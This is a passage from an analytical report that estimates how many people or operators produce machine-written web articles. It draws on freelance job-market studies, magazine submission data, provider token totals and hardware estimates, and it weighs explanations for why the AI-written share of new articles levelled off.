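At the other extreme, 10 million people could each have generated one article for 0.075 cents. The volume is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it how many people were involved. Counting websites doesn't settle this either, because one operator can own hundreds, as AutoBait's did. If each of AutoBait's 200 sites published two dozen articles a day, it would take about 2,000 such networks to produce 10 million in a day.

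Text can be cheap because a few busy providers run full batches or because many hosts compete, so its low price doesn't show how many operators there are. Anyone who wants that number can count the hosts, as Wickham did for Kimi K3.

More useful evidence helps distinguish one operator from thousands. Examples are the shared advertising accounts that Manach looks for and the prompts that DoubleVerify found in the code of AutoBait's sites. Model providers have better evidence in their payment and usage records, but outsiders see it only when a provider publishes a case.

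### Are clients hiring fewer writers?

If many businesses have begun generating their own text, they should be hiring fewer freelance writers. Several studies of online job platforms have found a fall in such hiring.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) uses difference-in-differences to compare how the freelance market changed after ChatGPT's release in the types of work most exposed to it and in other types. Anything that affected both equally, such as a recession, cancels out. Demand for the exposed work fell. The number of freelancers offering to do it also fell, but by less, so each job attracted more bids.

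*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, cites an estimate by Demirci and colleagues that job posts for easily automated writing and coding work fell 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell 17 percent after image generators arrived. Since the two kinds of work declined after different tools appeared, an unrelated cause is less likely. But the 21 percent combines writing with coding, so the fall for writing alone could be larger or smaller. The study also cites Hui and colleagues, who found that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost both jobs and earnings. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for writing and translation fell, most sharply for short-term jobs.

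This happened before most of the fall in token prices. In mid-2023, GPT-4's output cost 120 times as much as GPT-6 Luna's does now. But clients could already use ChatGPT for free, which probably mattered more to them than token prices.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, provides newer figures. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall. Over the next year, content writing's share of all posts fell by almost a third, from 1.84 to 1.27 percent. These figures are purely descriptive, and because they start after ChatGPT's release, they miss the earliest losses.

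The report also tests whether the kinds of work that people often do with ChatGPT lost ground on Upwork. Of 63 categories, 43 fitted the pattern, either because people often used ChatGPT for that work and the work's share of posts fell, or because they rarely did and its share rose. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, notes that web developers completed more jobs and earned more after ChatGPT's release. It adds that freelance platforms react unusually quickly to new technology because they have high turnover and little regulation. The losses there may therefore be larger than those among writers with permanent jobs.

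Job posts can't show how many people run generators. If 1,000 posts disappear, 1,000 small businesses may have started using ChatGPT, or one content mill may have stopped hiring. Some freelancers also use a model and need less time for each job. In an experiment cited in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 percent.

Two details in the Upwork report suggest that many clients now generate text themselves. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations that excluded schoolwork. Among Upwork posts that involved AI, requests for AI-generated writing fell as a share of the work between 2023 and 2025. Clients may no longer have needed to pay someone to type the prompts, though it is also possible that other AI work grew faster.

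### Counting submissions

Magazines, bookshops and conferences receive text from named accounts, so their records are a better guide than web pages to how many people are submitting it. In February 2023 the American science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories that month, along with about 700 by human writers. Its editor, Neil Clarke, blamed people who promoted ChatGPT as a way to make easy money. Those 500 stories are better evidence of many separate users than millions of web pages would be, because someone had to submit each one, hoping for a fee, although one person could have used several names.

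In September 2023, Amazon limited each account on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day, though it said it had not seen a spike in the number of books. Under a limit like this, 3,000 new books in one day would need at least 1,000 accounts. The number of accounts does not show how many operators there are, because one operator can open many accounts.

Conference papers list their authors, but the number of papers can rise for reasons unrelated to language models. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 3,240 in 2017 to 6,743 in 2019, before any model could write a convincing paper. A rise in papers per author since 2022 would be stronger evidence of model use than a rise in the total, but it would not distinguish researchers who generate whole papers from those who use a model to run experiments or correct their English.

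### Web text and the world's tokens

Providers report token totals much larger than anything visible on the web. According to Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, Google's services processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's APIs alone handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up 40 percent in three months. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter.

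These totals probably include prompts as well as answers. Epoch AI assumes eight input tokens for each output token in its calculation for Google. The last column of the table applies that ratio to all three totals and compares the resulting output with the illustrative 15 billion tokens of web articles a day.

| Total | Tokens a day | Web articles as a share of all tokens | As a share of output only |
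|---|---|---|---|
| Google's APIs, third quarter of 2026 | 46 trillion | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| All Google services, May 2026 | 105 trillion | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| All providers, estimate cited in May 2026 | 440 trillion | 0.003% | 0.03% |

The figure of 10 million articles is an assumption, but the result hardly depends on it. Even a billion machine-written articles a day would make up only about 3 percent of all providers' output, which is equivalent to about 33 billion 1,500-token articles a day, or four for every person on Earth. Nearly all generated text must therefore go somewhere other than public web pages.

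Much of the generated text goes into software. In May 2026 Google's own developers were using more than 3 trillion tokens a day in their AI tools, according to Pichai. Search summaries, chatbot conversations and business documents account for more of the text. Pichai put the use of "top companies" at about a trillion tokens a day. A publisher could generate a year's worth of the illustrative articles, 5.5 trillion tokens, without standing out among these customers, since one of them would use that many tokens in less than a week.

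The disclosures show that many organisations use models heavily. According to Pichai, by July 2026 nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year, and more than 2,000 had each processed over 100 billion. These figures are far better evidence of widespread use than the amount of text on the web. But they don't show what those customers wrote or whether they published it, and they omit anyone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines.

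Chip supply does not limit the amount of web text either. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise an estimate of how many AI agents the world's hardware could support, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. The researchers used actual and projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to work out how many chips manufacturers could build, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI puts the total at 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open-weight model.

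If each agent wrote 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI required in its May calculation, it would produce about 2,000 of the illustrative articles a day. About 5,000 agents, or 0.015 percent of the lowest estimate, could then write all 10 million. Delays in building data centres could reduce the number of agents considerably, but a small share of them would still be enough. One company could run all 5,000, so the estimate is not a count of independent actors.

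### Why did the share of new articles level off?

Graphite found that the machine-written share of new English articles stayed at about half from early 2025 to March 2026. Over the same period, Google's token total grew almost sevenfold. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. If cost had been limiting publishers' use of machine-written text, the machine-written share should have kept rising.

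The cost had probably stopped mattering to them by then, since an article already cost a fraction of a cent in 2024. OpenAI's and Anthropic's largest price cuts also came in the summer of 2026, after Graphite's data end. A flat share doesn't necessarily mean a flat number of articles, since the share would stay the same if human-written and AI-generated articles both doubled.

Each of the likely explanations predicts something that researchers could check:

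| Explanation | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Limited demand: publishers already have as many articles as they can profit from | The number of machine-written articles doesn't respond to cheaper tokens, but rises when advertising rates or audiences grow |
| Search penalties: machine-written articles rank too low to attract readers | Growth stops at sites that depend on search but continues at those that find readers through email, social media or Google Discover |
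| Missed text: detectors fail to recognise newer writing | Better detectors find a rising share in the same archived articles, or existing ones miss more text that researchers know came from new models |

Missed text is the least convincing of these as a full explanation. Graphite's detectors caught 98.9 percent of unedited articles by three recent models. If the true share had risen from 50 to 60 percent while the measured share stayed flat, the detection rate would have had to fall to about 82 percent. Publishers editing their drafts more or using models that Graphite didn't test could explain such a drop, but detection would also have had to worsen at just the right pace to hide the growth for a year. Pangram's software, which Graphite also used, detected accelerating growth among all pages over the same period. Detectors could still be missing a larger share of AI-written articles than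 of other AI-written pages, since professional publishers may be more likely to edit what a model writes.

Search penalties fit more of the evidence. Machine-written articles are rare in Google's search results but did much better in Discover. Poor rankings explain the timing, though, only if publishers noticed them or Google became stricter around the start of 2025. Researchers could test this by grouping sites according to where their readers come from and following each group over time. None of the four web studies did this.

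Limited demand and search penalties also overlap, because an owner whose articles attract no readers has little reason to publish more. Google could help separate the two explanations by ranking machine-written articles higher. If the number of such articles then rose within a few months, that would suggest poor rankings had been holding publishers back. If it didn't rise, publishers were probably already meeting demand. For now, a shortage of readers, partly caused by search rankings, seems the most likely reason for the plateau.

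The number of operators could have changed a great deal while the machine-written share stayed flat. For example, thousands of newcomers may have started small sites as larger content farms closed or published less.
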